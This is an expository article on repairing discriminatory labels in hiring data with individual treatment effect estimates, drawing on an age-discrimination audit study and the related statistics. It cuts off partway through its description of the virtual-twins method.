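# Repairing Discriminatory Labels with Individual Treatment Effect Estimates: Fairness Gains and Losses in AUC

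## Why recorded decisions mislead fairness tests

Label repair is a technique for training and testing classifiers on records of human decisions when some of those decisions were probably discriminatory. An analyst estimates which decisions would have been the opposite if the person had belonged to a different group, reverses them in the data, and trains or tests the classifier on the result. The analyst is estimating the individual treatment effect (ITE), which is the difference between a person's outcomes under two treatments, with group membership as the treatment.

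*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) applies label repair to age discrimination in hiring. Its data come from an audit study, a field experiment in which researchers send real employers applications from comparable fictitious applicants in different groups. Label repair addresses a weakness in the ordinary fairness check, which compares a classifier's predictions with the same decisions that are suspected of being discriminatory.

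### A classifier built on past callbacks

An employer with thousands of applications and few interview slots may want software to sort them. Developers usually build it from past applications and the employer's response to each. The recorded facts about an applicant are the features. For Sariola and colleagues, these include city, gender, current employment, college attendance, typing speed, whether the résumé lists Spanish, and age group. The employer's response is the label, which is 1 for a callback (an invitation to interview) and 0 for none.

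The analyst then splits the records into training data and test data. A learning algorithm uses the training data to fit a rule that turns features into a score, here an estimated probability of a callback. The analyst runs the rule on the test data, which were not used in the fitting, and counts how often its predictions agree with the labels.

All of this treats the label as the right answer, but a callback is only one employer's decision, and age, sex or race may have influenced it. These are protected attributes, meaning that the law restricts decisions based on them. The recorded label, which is the human decision stored in the data, may therefore differ from the unbiased label, which is the decision that a process free of discrimination would have produced. The unbiased label is usually unobservable. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*,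 gave an early formal account of this distinction. They assume that an unbiased labelling rule exists and that a decision-maker who means to be accurate, but is biased against certain groups, overwrites it. The recorded rule is then the one closest to the unbiased rule among all rules with a given amount of bias.

Label bias is a systematic difference between recorded and unbiased labels that depends on group membership. An employer who misplaces every tenth application produces wrong labels, but does so equally for every group. Such errors are less troubling because, as a theorem in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows, if labels are wrong at the same rates in every group, a classifier with equal error rates across groups on the noisy labels also has equal true positive rates on the clean ones. If the rates of wrong labels differ between groups, this guarantee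 no longer holds, and a classifier can pass the test on the noisy labels but fail it on the clean ones.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measure label bias as the share of truly positive cases in the disadvantaged group whose recorded label is negative. At 0.2, one in five older applicants who merited a callback is recorded as rejected. Sariola and colleagues also allow for the opposite error, in which younger applicants received callbacks they would not have received had they been older.

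Leaving the protected attribute out of the features does little to stop a model from absorbing label bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) shows this with 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. The researchers treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, added a bonus averaging *b* points to men's scores, subtracted the same from women's, and trained models on the altered scores without a gender feature. They then compared predictions for male-presenting and female-presenting versions of the same application. In theory, altering the scores should widen the gap between these predictions by 2*b* times a measure of how strongly the application's text reveals gender. They estimated this measure at 0.91, so the model should absorb nearly all of the added bias, and the measured gap broadly matched that prediction.

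Biased labels and missing features can both skew a model, and the two causes are hard to tell apart from the model's output alone. For example, an internal Amazon hiring algorithm reportedly marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Most accounts blame biased hiring records, but Isley and colleagues point out that unbiased labels could produce the same pattern if the features omit a job-relevant factor correlated with gender.

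### How copying discrimination raises AUC

Only about 16 percent of the applicants in the age data received a callback, so a program that rejected everybody would be right 84 percent of the time. For this reason Sariola and colleagues measure predictive performance with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one:

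AUC = (pairs in which the positive case scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (n₁ × n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of positive cases and n₀ the number of negative cases. A value of 1 means that every positive case ranks above every negative one, and 0.5 is what random ranking would give on average. The formula doesn't use a cut-off between callback and rejection, but it does depend on the labels, which determine which cases are positive.

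An example with five invented applicants shows the consequence. It compares two sets of scores that are identical except that one subtracts 0.3 for older applicants.

| Applicant | Age group | Recorded label | Unbiased label | Score, no age penalty | Score, age penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Younger | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | Older | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | Younger | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
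| D | Younger | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| E | Older | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The employer turned B down because of age. In the recorded labels, two positives (A and C) and three negatives form six positive-negative pairs. Without the penalty, A outranks all three negatives but C ranks below B, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. With the penalty, B drops below C and AUC rises to 1. In the unbiased labels, B is positive, so the scores without the penalty have an AUC of 1, while the penalised scores have an AUC of 0.83 because B ranks below D. An analyst who has only the recorded labels would choose the discriminatory, penalised scores because their AUC is higher.

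### False positive rates and their denominators

A fairness measure computed on the same labels has the same weakness. Sariola and colleagues rely mainly on the false positive rate (FPR), which needs a cut-off. They rank the test applicants by score and count the top 16 percent as the classifier's callbacks, matching the employers' overall rate. A false positive (FP) is an applicant with a negative label to whom the classifier gives a callback. A true negative (TN) is one with a negative label whom it rejects. For each group,

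FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

The denominator is the number of actual negatives, meaning everyone in the group whose label is 0. In words, the rate is the share of applicants who should not have had a callback but get one from the classifier. The false positive rate disparity (FPRD) is the difference between the groups:

FPRD = FPR of younger applicants − FPR of older applicants

A positive value means that older applicants are at a disadvantage, because unqualified younger applicants get through more often than unqualified older ones.

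FPRD depends on which applicants should not have had a callback, and discrimination makes some of the recorded labels wrong about this. If an employer rejected an older applicant because of age, the label is 0, so a callback from the classifier counts as a false positive and raises the older group's rate. If a younger applicant got a callback only for being young, the label is 1, so a callback from the classifier counts as correct and adds nothing to the younger group's rate. Both errors make FPRD smaller than it would be on unbiased labels, so a classifier that disadvantages older applicants can have an FPRD near zero.

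*Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on production systems, found that many popular fairness measures rely on the evaluation labels being true, and that researchers often concede the labels might be biased but rarely measure by how much. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe a firm that trains a hiring model on employees' performance reviews and then checks its fairness on a held-out part of the same data. If managers' reviews are skewed against some groups, the check will be skewed in the same way. Of the 14 benchmark data sets they examined, 69 percent had a doubtful outcome measure of this sort. Demographic parity was the most robust measure in their analysis. It compares only the rates at which groups receive positive predictions, so it needs no labels, but it also ignores qualifications.

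More label bias can shrink the gap that a fairness test measures. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an experiment on face images that had both corrupted and clean labels. As label corruption rose from 50 to 75 percent, the gap in prediction quality between groups narrowed from 11.4 to 10.0 percent when measured on the corrupted labels, but widened from 5.5 to 17.0 percent when measured on the clean ones. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect."

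Even with better labels, FPRD can mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that a group's false positive rate rises with its base rate, the share of its members who are positive. A higher false positive rate for younger applicants might therefore mean that they were held to a lower standard, or only that more of them were qualified. The second explanation is much less likely in an audit study, because the applicants are comparable by design.

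### Equalised base rate training

One common remedy, equalised base rate (EBR) training, deletes training examples at random until the groups have equal rates of positive labels. In the age data, employers called back 2,505 of 13,401 younger applicants (18.7 percent) and 3,587 of 25,532 older ones (14.0 percent). Sariola and colleagues delete older applicants without a callback. Across the whole data set, they would have to remove about 6,300 of these 21,945 applicants to equalise the rates. The older group has the same callback rate as the younger one in the remaining data, so a classifier fitted to it will tend to give older applicants higher scores than before.

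Randomly deleting rejected older applicants changes no labels. The deletion is as likely to remove an applicant whom employers rejected for age as one they rejected for weak qualifications, so on average the share of wrong labels among the remaining rejected older applicants does not change. Younger applicants who got a callback only because they were young all stay in the data, still marked as successes. The test data and their recorded labels are also unchanged.

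Independent evidence also shows that equal base rates do not guarantee smaller gaps. In *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, Li, Goel and Ash (2022) built a data set of about 1.5 million criminal cases from Wisconsin to predict reoffending. They equalised base rates by randomly deleting records of African American defendants who had reoffended, but this did not necessarily reduce disparities. Of the five training sets they compared, the one with equal numbers of Black and white defendants for each outcome produced the greatest unfairness.

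### A worked example with 100 negatives in each group

Sariola and colleagues use invented numbers to show how far a few labels can move FPRD. Each age group has 100 people whose recorded label is negative. The classifier gives callbacks to 30 of them in the younger group and 20 in the older group, so the false positive rates are 0.30 and 0.20, and their difference, FPRD, is 0.10.

Suppose that 20 younger applicants with recorded callbacks should not have received them. The classifier gave callbacks to 15 of the 20, so correcting the labels changes those 15 from true positives to false positives. The other five, whom the classifier rejected, change from false negatives to true negatives. Suppose also that 20 older applicants with recorded rejections should have received callbacks. Fifteen of them were among the classifier's 20 false positives in that group and become true positives. The other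 five change from true negatives to false negatives.

| | Younger, recorded labels | Younger, changed labels | Older, recorded labels | Older, changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual negatives | 100 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| False positives | 30 | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| True negatives | 70 | 75 | 80 | 75 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.20 | 0.0625 |

Changing 40 labels raises the FPRD from 0.10 to 0.375 − 0.0625 = 0.3125, even though the classifier's decisions stay the same.

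The size of the jump depends on the assumption that the classifier gave callbacks to 15 of the 20 people whose labels change in each group. If it had rejected all 40, the rates would be 30/120 and 20/80, both 0.25, with no disparity. If it had given callbacks to all 40, the rates would be 50/120 and 0/80, for an FPRD of 0.417. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, prove the general rule for a group with hidden positives, here the older one. The group's true false positive rate is lower than its measured rate when the share of hidden positives that the classifier marks as positive is larger than the measured rate, and higher when that share is smaller. In the example, the share is 75 percent and the measured rate is 20 percent, so the older group's true rate is lower.

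Fifteen of 20 seems reasonable for the younger group, since a classifier trained on the employers' decisions should often repeat them. It seems high for the older group, because the classifier would also reject many people whom employers had rejected for age. If the older group's figure were five of 20 instead, its rate would be 15/80, or 0.1875, and FPRD would also be 0.1875. That is still nearly double the original figure, though well short of triple.

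Repairing the labels therefore requires deciding how many to change and whose. The number matters even when the mix stays the same. If eight labels were changed in each group, six of them for applicants the classifier calls back, FPRD would be 0.18. Ordinary hiring records are little help in choosing the number, because the younger applicants in the pool may really have been better qualified, in which case nobody knows what the callback rates should have been. An audit study provides a target, since comparable applicants should get callbacks at equal rates. Choosing whose labels to change is harder, because they should belong to applicants for whom age decided the outcome, and no employer considered the same applicant at two ages.

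## What field experiments show about discrimination in hiring

The target of equal callback rates comes from the design of audit studies. Some audit studies use fictitious applicants, and economists call these correspondence studies. Others use pairs of real people, for example one black and one white. Researchers coach each pair to present themselves alike, send both to the same employer, and record who gets a job offer.

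Paper applications are cheap, so samples can run to tens of thousands instead of hundreds. They also remove the testers' influence on the results. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, recounts that in one prominent series of US audits the trainers told testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination". Testers who expected bad treatment may have behaved in ways that brought it about. However, paper applications show only who gets an interview, not who gets the job.

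### What the random draw does

Ordinary hiring data cannot isolate the effect of age. For example, older people stay unemployed longer, but this may be because they hold out for higher pay or search more narrowly. In a correspondence study, researchers write every qualification themselves and assign skills to applicants at random. With enough applications, each age group has nearly the same mix of skills, cities and résumé layouts. If callback rates differ by more than expected from chance, the difference must come from how employers responded to age.

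The callback gap therefore estimates the average ITE of age. It is a net figure:

gap = share who would get a callback only if younger − share who would get one only if older

A gap of six percentage points means that at least six in 100 older applicants did not get a callback because of their age. The true number is higher if some employers prefer older applicants, because those employers' choices narrow the gap.

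The gap does not show why employers discriminate. One employer may dislike hiring older people, which economists call taste discrimination. Another may assume older applicants are less productive on average in ways the résumé doesn't show, which is statistical discrimination. US law forbids both, so the distinction matters little for finding unlawful decisions.

### The age experiment

Sariola and colleagues train classifiers on data from *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (Neumark, Burn and Button, 2015), at the time by far the largest field experiment on age discrimination in hiring. The researchers sent 40,223 applications to about 13,000 openings, roughly three per opening, in 12 cities across 11 states. The share of the population aged 62 or over ranged from 12 percent in Salt Lake City to 35 percent in Sarasota. Applicants were 29 to 31, 49 to 51 or 64 to 66 years old. They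 applied for administrative jobs (women only), sales jobs (both sexes), and security and janitorial jobs (men only).

Employers replied by voicemail or email, and the researchers matched 6,179 positive responses to applications. The table gives the callback rates.

| Occupation and sex | Applications | Age 29–31 | Age 49–51 | Age 64–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative, women | 24,350 | 14.4% | 10.3% | 7.6% |
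| Sales, women | 4,707 | 28.7% | 25.9% | 18.4% |
| Sales, men | 5,348 | 20.9% | 21.1% | 14.7% |
| Security, men | 4,138 | 24.3% | 21.6% | 21.7% |
| Janitors, men | 1,680 | 32.1% | 33.5% | 25.9% |
| All | 40,223 | 18.7% | 15.4% | 12.2% |

Across all jobs, the oldest applicants got about a third fewer callbacks than the youngest. In administrative work, the callback rate fell by nearly half. The differences for security guards were small enough to be due to chance, and middle-aged men did about as well as young men in sales and janitorial work. In sales, the only occupation that allows a direct comparison of the sexes, the gap between the youngest and oldest applicants was 10.3 percentage points for women and 6.2 for men.

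The overall figures depend heavily on administrative jobs, which account for 61 percent of the applications. Sariola and colleagues also merge the two upper age bands into a single older group. Their gap of 4.7 points is therefore an average of two gaps, about 3.3 points for people around 50 and 6.5 points for people around 65.

Adjusting for skills and résumé features hardly changes the results, as expected if the random assignment worked. The estimated effect of being aged 64 to 66 is −6.2 points with or without the résumé features.

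### How much experience an older applicant should have

Earlier experiments on age usually gave older and younger applicants the same work history, so that only age differed. But a 65-year-old whose résumé lists no more experience than a 30-year-old's may seem to have a long employment gap. An employer who rejects that applicant may be reacting to the gap, in which case the experiment would overstate age discrimination.

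Neumark and colleagues therefore wrote several kinds of résumé for older applicants. Some listed the same experience as the young applicants' résumés, and others listed experience that fitted the applicant's age. Others included "bridge jobs", the less demanding jobs that many people take on the way to retirement. Some of these applicants had already moved to a bridge job, while for others the job they were applying for would be the bridge job. The janitor applications had no bridge versions.

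For all jobs combined, the kind of résumé made little difference to the gap in callbacks between the oldest and young applicants, and the variation could easily have arisen by chance. Callbacks for the oldest group were 6.2 points lower than for young applicants with a young person's experience, 5.8 points lower with experience that fitted their age, and 5.4 points lower with either bridge history.

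Janitors were the exception. Older men with a young person's work history had a callback rate 9.4 points lower than young men, but for older men with a full history the gap was only 1.7 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Much of the apparent discrimination against older janitors seems to come from giving them a young person's work history.

### The Heckman–Siegelman critique

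James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a deeper objection in 1993. A fair employer may call back two groups at different rates even if their résumés are identical and they have the same average quality in everything the résumés omit. Greater variation in unobserved quality within one group is enough to cause this.

The argument assumes that an employer calls back anyone whose productivity seems to exceed a threshold:

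callback if βX + U + γ > c

*X* is the quality shown on the résumé and β is what it is worth to the employer. *U* is the quality that the résumé does not show. It averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation σ, which measures how widely it varies, may differ between them. The threshold is *c*. The term γ is zero for younger applicants and, if the employer discriminates, negative for older ones. If *U* follows a normal distribution, then

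probability of a callback = Φ((βX + γ − c) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

If the researchers write résumés weak enough that βX is below *c*, an applicant needs a high *U* to clear the threshold, and the group whose *U* varies more contains more such people. An employer who knows this will favour that group even without prejudice against the other. With strong résumés the advantage reverses, because only applicants with a very low *U* fail, and the more variable group also has more of them.

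Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, illustrated the problem for black and white applicants with variances of 2.25 and 1, which correspond to standard deviations of 1.5 and 1. If older applicants have the larger standard deviation, the formula gives these callback rates:

| | βX − c | γ for older applicants | Younger (σ = 1) | Older (σ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak résumés, no discrimination | −1 | 0 | 15.9% | 25.2% |
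| Strong résumés, no discrimination | 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 74.8% |
| Weak résumés, discrimination | −1 | −0.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The first employer appears to discriminate against younger applicants and the second against older ones, but neither does. The third discriminates against older applicants, even though its callback rates are equal for both groups.

The direction of the bias depends on which group's unobserved skills vary more and on whether the invented résumés are weak or strong compared with those employers usually receive. Researchers rarely know either. The problem is serious for studies of age discrimination. Economists expect people's unobserved skills to diverge over a career, as some keep training and others don't, so older applicants may well vary more than younger ones.

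The critique rests on a simplified model of hiring. In a correspondence study the employer sees no information about *U*, so the model, read strictly, implies that every employer facing the same résumés should make the same choice. Neumark avoids this by assuming that firms value unobserved quality differently, or that employers make random errors in guessing it.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark found that the effects of skills on callbacks can reveal how much unobserved quality varies within each group. If it varies widely in a group, one more skill on the résumé is weaker evidence of whether a member of that group clears the threshold. A skill worth β should therefore raise the term inside Φ by β/σ, which is smaller for the group with the larger σ.

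For the third employer in the table, adding a skill worth 0.3 to every résumé raises the term inside Φ from −1 to −0.7 for younger applicants, and their callback rate from 15.9 to 24.2 percent. For older applicants, the term rises from −1 to only −0.8, and the callback rate from 15.9 to 21.2 percent. Because the skill has an effect of 0.3 for younger applicants and 0.2 for older ones, the analyst infers that σ for the older group is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Multiplying the older group's starting value of −1 by 1.5 gives −1.5, which is 0.5 below the younger group's −1. This difference, γ = −0.5, is the discrimination that does not show up in the equal callback rates.

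The method requires employers to value a skill equally in applicants from both groups. Researchers can check this only if they have data on several skills, by testing whether the ratio of a skill's effect in one group to its effect in the other is the same for every skill. The method also needs résumés that differ in quality, which many audit studies lack because their designers try to make all the applicants equally good.

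Neumark applied the correction to 4,784 applications with black-sounding or white-sounding names from an earlier experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. The uncorrected gap was 3.0 percentage points against black applicants. The corrected estimates ranged from 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the sample and the adjustments. In simulated data, the method recovered the known amount of discrimination. When Neumark broke the equal-worth assumption in one simulated case, the estimate had the wrong size but the right direction.

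### Corrected results for older women and men

Neumark and colleagues applied the same correction to the youngest and oldest applicants in the age experiment. The skills included a college degree, Spanish, volunteer work, an employee-of-the-month award, and others specific to each occupation, such as typing speed for administrative jobs. The gaps below are in percentage points, with the standard error of the corrected estimate in brackets.

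| Occupation and sex | Uncorrected gap | Standard deviation of *U*, older relative to younger | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative, women | −6.7 | 0.94 | −5.4 (2.8) |
| Sales, women | −9.3 | 1.44 | −16.1 (3.4) |
| Sales, men | −4.4 | 0.84 | −0.5 (3.9) |
| Security, men | −2.8 | 1.16 | −5.8 (3.0) |
| Janitors, men | −6.2 | 1.66 | −15.3 (8.2) |
| All | −6.2 | 1.09 | −8.0 (2.2) |

For women, there is still evidence of discrimination in both occupations after the correction. The estimate for administrative jobs is somewhat smaller and less certain than before, but it rises to 8.1 points, with much stronger statistical support, when the researchers drop responses that looked like spam.

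The evidence for men is much weaker. The gap almost disappears in sales, and in security it is larger but uncertain. The large gap for janitors includes résumés with limited work histories. Among résumés with a full work history, the gap was half as large and no longer statistically significant.

These corrected figures should be read with some caution, especially in sales. The correction compares how strongly skills affect callbacks, and in sales skills barely affected them, so both the 16-point gap for saleswomen and the near-zero gap for salesmen rest on weak information. The standard error for salesmen is also large enough that the data are compatible with a true gap of seven points, so it is unclear whether employers discriminate against older salesmen. The strongest evidence in the study comes from the administrative jobs, which had more than 24,000 applications and a similar gap before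 and after the correction.

### When equal callback rates are the right target

If the critique is right, a fair employer might not call back both age groups at the same rate. This could undermine the target for label repair, depending on what counts as fair.

One possible standard is an employer who cannot see the applicant's age and can respond only to the résumé. Since the researchers assigned the skills at random, such an employer would call back the two age groups at nearly the same rate, whatever their variances. However, many of the older applicants had longer work histories, and an employer who valued the extra years would call them back more often even without knowing their age. The small differences between résumé types suggest that this matters little outside janitorial work.

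Neumark prefers a different standard, in which only γ counts as discrimination. An employer may then take into account that one group varies more, as long as the employer does not penalize anyone for belonging to that group. One reason is that, as far as Neumark knows, legal writing does not treat assumptions about variance as discriminatory. The other is that these assumptions matter more in an experiment than in real hiring, because researchers give their applicants a narrow range of qualifications while real applicants differ widely.

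Under Neumark's standard, equal callback rates are a reasonable target for the data as a whole but less reasonable for some occupations. For all jobs combined, the difference in variance raised older applicants' callback rate by an estimated 2.0 points, with a standard error of 2.3, so the true effect could well be zero. The estimates were an increase of 8.6 points for saleswomen and a decrease of 4.3 points for salesmen. If these estimates are right, equalising callback rates would undercorrect for discrimination against older saleswomen and overcorrect for older salesmen, but the sales estimates are the least reliable in the study.

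### Several applications to one vacancy

Sending several applicants to the same opening holds constant the employer, the pay and the competing candidates. Random assignment already balances these on average, so the main benefit is that researchers can see how individual employers decide. For example, in each test in the in-person audits that Heckman reviews, a black and a white applicant sought the same job.

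| City | Pairs | Both got the job | Neither did | Only the white applicant | Only the black applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 197 | 22 | 147 | 19 | 9 |
| Washington | 241 | 40 | 141 | 46 | 14 |
| Denver | 145 | 23 | 103 | 7 | 12 |

Heckman stresses that employers treated the black and white applicants alike in 75 to 87 percent of the tests, and sees only a slight preference for white applicants. But in most of those cases the employer rejected both, which is little evidence of whom the employer would have preferred. In Washington, 60 employers chose just one of the two, and 46 of them chose the white applicant. But in Denver, the few employers who chose just one favoured black applicants.

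A split decision does not prove that race decided the outcome, because the testers were different people and the employer may have lost one application or filled the job before reading it. The same holds for the age experiment, where the younger and older applicants to an opening had different résumés. If an employer called back only one of them, that is only weak evidence about whether the other would have been called back at a different age.

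More applications per opening would help show how much employers differ. Suppose either that all employers call back 16 percent of young applicants, or that half of them call back 32 percent and the other half none. With one young applicant per opening, the data look the same in both cases. With two, both applicants get a callback at 2.6 percent of openings in the first case and 5.1 percent in the second. To measure how much the age gap varies between employers in this way, researchers need at least two applicants from each group, or four per opening, but the age experiment sent only about three.

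*Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020) developed this idea into a way of finding individual employers who discriminate. An earlier version, *Audits as Evidence* (2019), treats a correspondence study as many small experiments, one per job. The combined results show how common discrimination is, which helps the analyst judge how suspicious a single employer's pattern of callbacks is. In three existing data sets, Kline and Walters found that the effect of race or sex on callbacks varied strikingly between jobs, so an average gap can hide a minority of employers who discriminate heavily and a majority who don't discriminate at all.

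An estimated 17 percent of employers discriminate by race. At that rate, employers would discriminate in about 170 of every 1,000 jobs. An experiment that sent ten applications to each job would detect 12 to 17 of those 170 (7 to 10 percent) and wrongly flag fewer than two of the other 830 (under 0.2 percent). An ordinary test with a 5 percent error rate would wrongly flag about 40.

This result is useful to a regulator choosing whom to investigate, since nearly all the accusations would be correct. Kline and Walters conclude that small changes to existing experiments would make reliable monitoring possible. The result is much less encouraging for someone trying to correct every discriminatory decision in a data set, because even with ten applications to each job, more than 90 percent of the jobs where the employer discriminates would go undetected.

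Researchers can learn far more about a large company by testing many of its vacancies. The experiment behind *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) sent about 84,000 applications to a group of Fortune 500 firms, aiming to sample 125 entry-level openings per firm, each in a different county. This still gives very little evidence about any one hiring decision. The age experiment sent only about three applications per opening, so an analyst who wants to know how a particular applicant would have fared at another age has to rely mostly on similar applicants to other employers.

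## How the outcome in the other group is estimated

An analyst can use similar applicants to estimate how someone would have fared at another age. These estimates can be right on average even if the analyst learns very little about any one person.

### Potential outcomes

Each applicant has two potential outcomes. With "younger" as the treatment, Y(1) is the label the applicant would get as a younger person, and Y(0) is the label the same applicant would get as an older person. The applicant's individual treatment effect (ITE) is Y(1) − Y(0). A younger applicant's record contains only Y(1), and an older applicant's record contains only Y(0).

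Each applicant has two possible outcomes, one in each group, and each outcome is either 1 or 0, so there are four kinds of applicant. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, sort patients into the same four kinds by whether they would recover with treatment and whether they would recover without it.

| Kind of applicant | Y(1) | Y(0) | ITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback at either age | 1 | 1 | 0 |
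| Callback only if younger | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Callback only if older | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| No callback at either age | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Label repair mainly involves finding applicants who would get a callback if younger but not if older. However, the record does not show whether a younger applicant who got a callback would also have got one if older.

Analysts therefore estimate an average over all applicants with the same recorded features *x*:

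τ(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x] − E[Y(0) | X = x]

E[Y(1) | X = x] is the average of Y(1) among applicants with features *x*, which is the callback rate they would have if they were all younger. Sariola and colleagues, like many others, call τ(x) the ITE. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, objects to this usage because a person's own effect can differ from τ(x) in size and even in direction.

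Vegetabile's example has one recorded feature *x* and one unrecorded feature *z*, and the treatment's effect on a person is 1 + x + z. If *z* falls by one on average whenever *x* rises by one, the two cancel on average and τ(x) is 1 for everybody. But *z* varies widely among people with the same *x*. With the spread Vegetabile chose, the treatment harms about 36 percent of them. An analyst with unlimited data on *x* would still estimate a benefit of 1 for everyone.

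In the age experiment, the most important unrecorded feature is probably the employer's attitude. Two older applicants with identical résumés have the same τ(x), even if one applied to a firm that never interviews people over 60 and the other to a firm that ignores age. If the effect of age varies between jobs as much as Kline and Walters found for race and sex, τ(x) averages very different individual effects.

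### What the estimate assumes

Under certain assumptions, τ(x) equals the callback rate of younger applicants with features *x* minus that of older applicants with the same features. One assumption is that, among people with the same features, group membership is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Random assignment guarantees this in an audit study, but the assumption may fail badly in ordinary records. When Vegetabile let the unrecorded feature influence who got the treatment in a simulation, the mean squared error of the estimated τ(x) rose from at most 0.02 to 5.7.

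The analyst also needs overlap, meaning that both younger and older applicants could have the features in question. If every applicant with 40 years of experience is older, the data contain no younger applicants to compare them with.

The treatment must also mean the same thing for everyone. Merging the older applicants into one group violates this requirement, because Y(0) for a younger applicant then averages quite different outcomes at about age 50 and about age 65.

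Finally, one applicant's age must not affect another applicant's outcome. This assumption is doubtful when researchers send several fictitious applicants to the same employer. *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?* (Phillips, 2019) reanalysed several experiments and found that applicants got more callbacks when they were randomly grouped with stronger applicants.

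The age experiment had about one younger and two older applicants for every opening. If each opening received this mix, the younger applicant competed with two older ones, while each older applicant competed with one younger and one older applicant. An employer who considers older applicants weaker would then judge the younger applicant's fictitious rivals to be weaker than those of the older applicants. If Phillips's result also holds here, this would lower younger applicants' callback rate, raise older applicants' rate, and make the measured gap too small. The size of any such effect is unknown.

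### How many callbacks depended on age

Even if all the assumptions held and the sample were so large that chance played no part, the share of applicants who would get a callback only if younger would still be unknown. The experiment measures only the callback rates, 18.7 percent for younger applicants and 14.0 percent for older ones, and many combinations of the four kinds of applicant could produce these rates.

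Let *t* be the share who would get a callback at either age. The 18.7 percent consists of these applicants and those who would get a callback only if younger. The 14.0 percent consists of the same *t* and those who would get one only if older. Therefore

share with a callback only if younger = 18.7% − t

share with a callback only if older = 14.0% − t

share with no callback at either age = 100% − 18.7% − 14.0% + t

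None of these shares can be negative, so *t* must lie between 0 and 14.0 percent. Every value of *t* in this range fits the data equally well. The share with a callback only if younger is 18.7 percent at *t* = 0 and 4.6 percent at *t* = 14.0 percent (the rounded rates would give 4.7). The table shows both extremes and a case in which an applicant's two outcomes are statistically independent.

| | Nobody gets a callback only if older | Independent outcomes | Nobody gets a callback at both ages |
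|---|---|---|---|
| Callback at either age | 14.0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Callback only if younger | 4.6% | 16.1% | 18.7% |
| Callback only if older | 0% | 11.4% | 14.0% |
| No callback at either age | 81.3% | 69.9% | 67.3% |

The same bounds can be stated for the labels an analyst might change. Between 25 percent (4.6/18.7) and 100 percent of the younger applicants who got a callback would not have got one if they had been older. Judea Pearl named this share the probability of necessity. At least about 620 of the 2,505 callbacks to younger applicants therefore depended on age, and possibly all of them did. Of the 21,945 older applicants who were rejected, between about 1,190 and 4,770 would have got a callback if they had been younger.

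The upper extreme is hard to believe, because it implies that no applicant would have received a callback at both ages. The lower extreme requires monotonicity, the assumption that being younger never causes anyone to lose a callback. As *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) notes, this assumption reduces the range to a single value for people with given features. It is plausible for most employers but probably not for all, since some may prefer experienced staff. The true share is therefore probably above 4.6 percent, though the experiment cannot show by how much.

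More features can narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, applies the bounds to people with each set of features separately and averages the results. If p₁(x) and p₀(x) are the callback rates of younger and older applicants with features *x*, the share with a callback only if younger lies between

the average of max{p₁(x) − p₀(x), 0} and the average of min{p₁(x), 1 − p₀(x)}

The lower bound rises if some kinds of applicant do better when older. The upper bound falls only where the two callback rates add up to more than 100 percent. Occupation and sex barely narrow the range in the age data, because younger applicants did better overall in all five occupation-and-sex groups and no callback rate came near 50 percent. Callbacks are far too unpredictable for the range to shrink to a single value. Kallus proves that this happens only if, for almost every set of features, everyone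 in at least one of the two treatment groups has the same outcome.

Zhang and Richardson examine which intervals are guaranteed to contain a person's own effect with 95 percent probability, given only the two outcome rates from a randomised experiment of unlimited size. If both rates lie between 5 and 95 percent, as they do in the age experiment, the only such interval runs from −1 to 1, which includes every possible effect. A larger sample would make the estimate of the average gap more precise but would not narrow this interval.

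Medical researchers can sometimes observe both outcomes by giving one patient both treatments at different times. This is harder in hiring, because an employer who received the same résumé twice with different ages would probably notice.

### Virtual twins, step by step

The direct way to estimate τ(x) is to take the difference between the callback rates of younger and older applicants with exactly the features *x*. This fails when there are many features. Sariola and colleagues list 12 features with two possible values each, which makes 4,096 combinations. Three résumé templates and 12 cities raise the number to 147,456, nearly four times the number of applicants. Some combinations cannot occur, but many of the rest will have one applicant or none.

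Sariola and colleagues therefore use virtual twins. *Subgroup identification from randomized clinical trial data* (Foster, Taylor and Ruberg, 2011) introduced this method to find patients who respond unusually well to a drug. It relies on a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts applicants by one feature after another, such as whether the résumé lists Spanish, into final groups called leaves. For a new applicant, it predicts the callback rate of the leaf that applicant falls into. Each tree in the forest is built on a different random sample of applicants, with a random selection of features available at each split. The forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions.

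The method has four steps:

1. Fit one forest to all applicants, younger and older together, with the age group as one of the features and the recorded label as the outcome.
2. Run each applicant's record through the forest to get a predicted probability of a callback.
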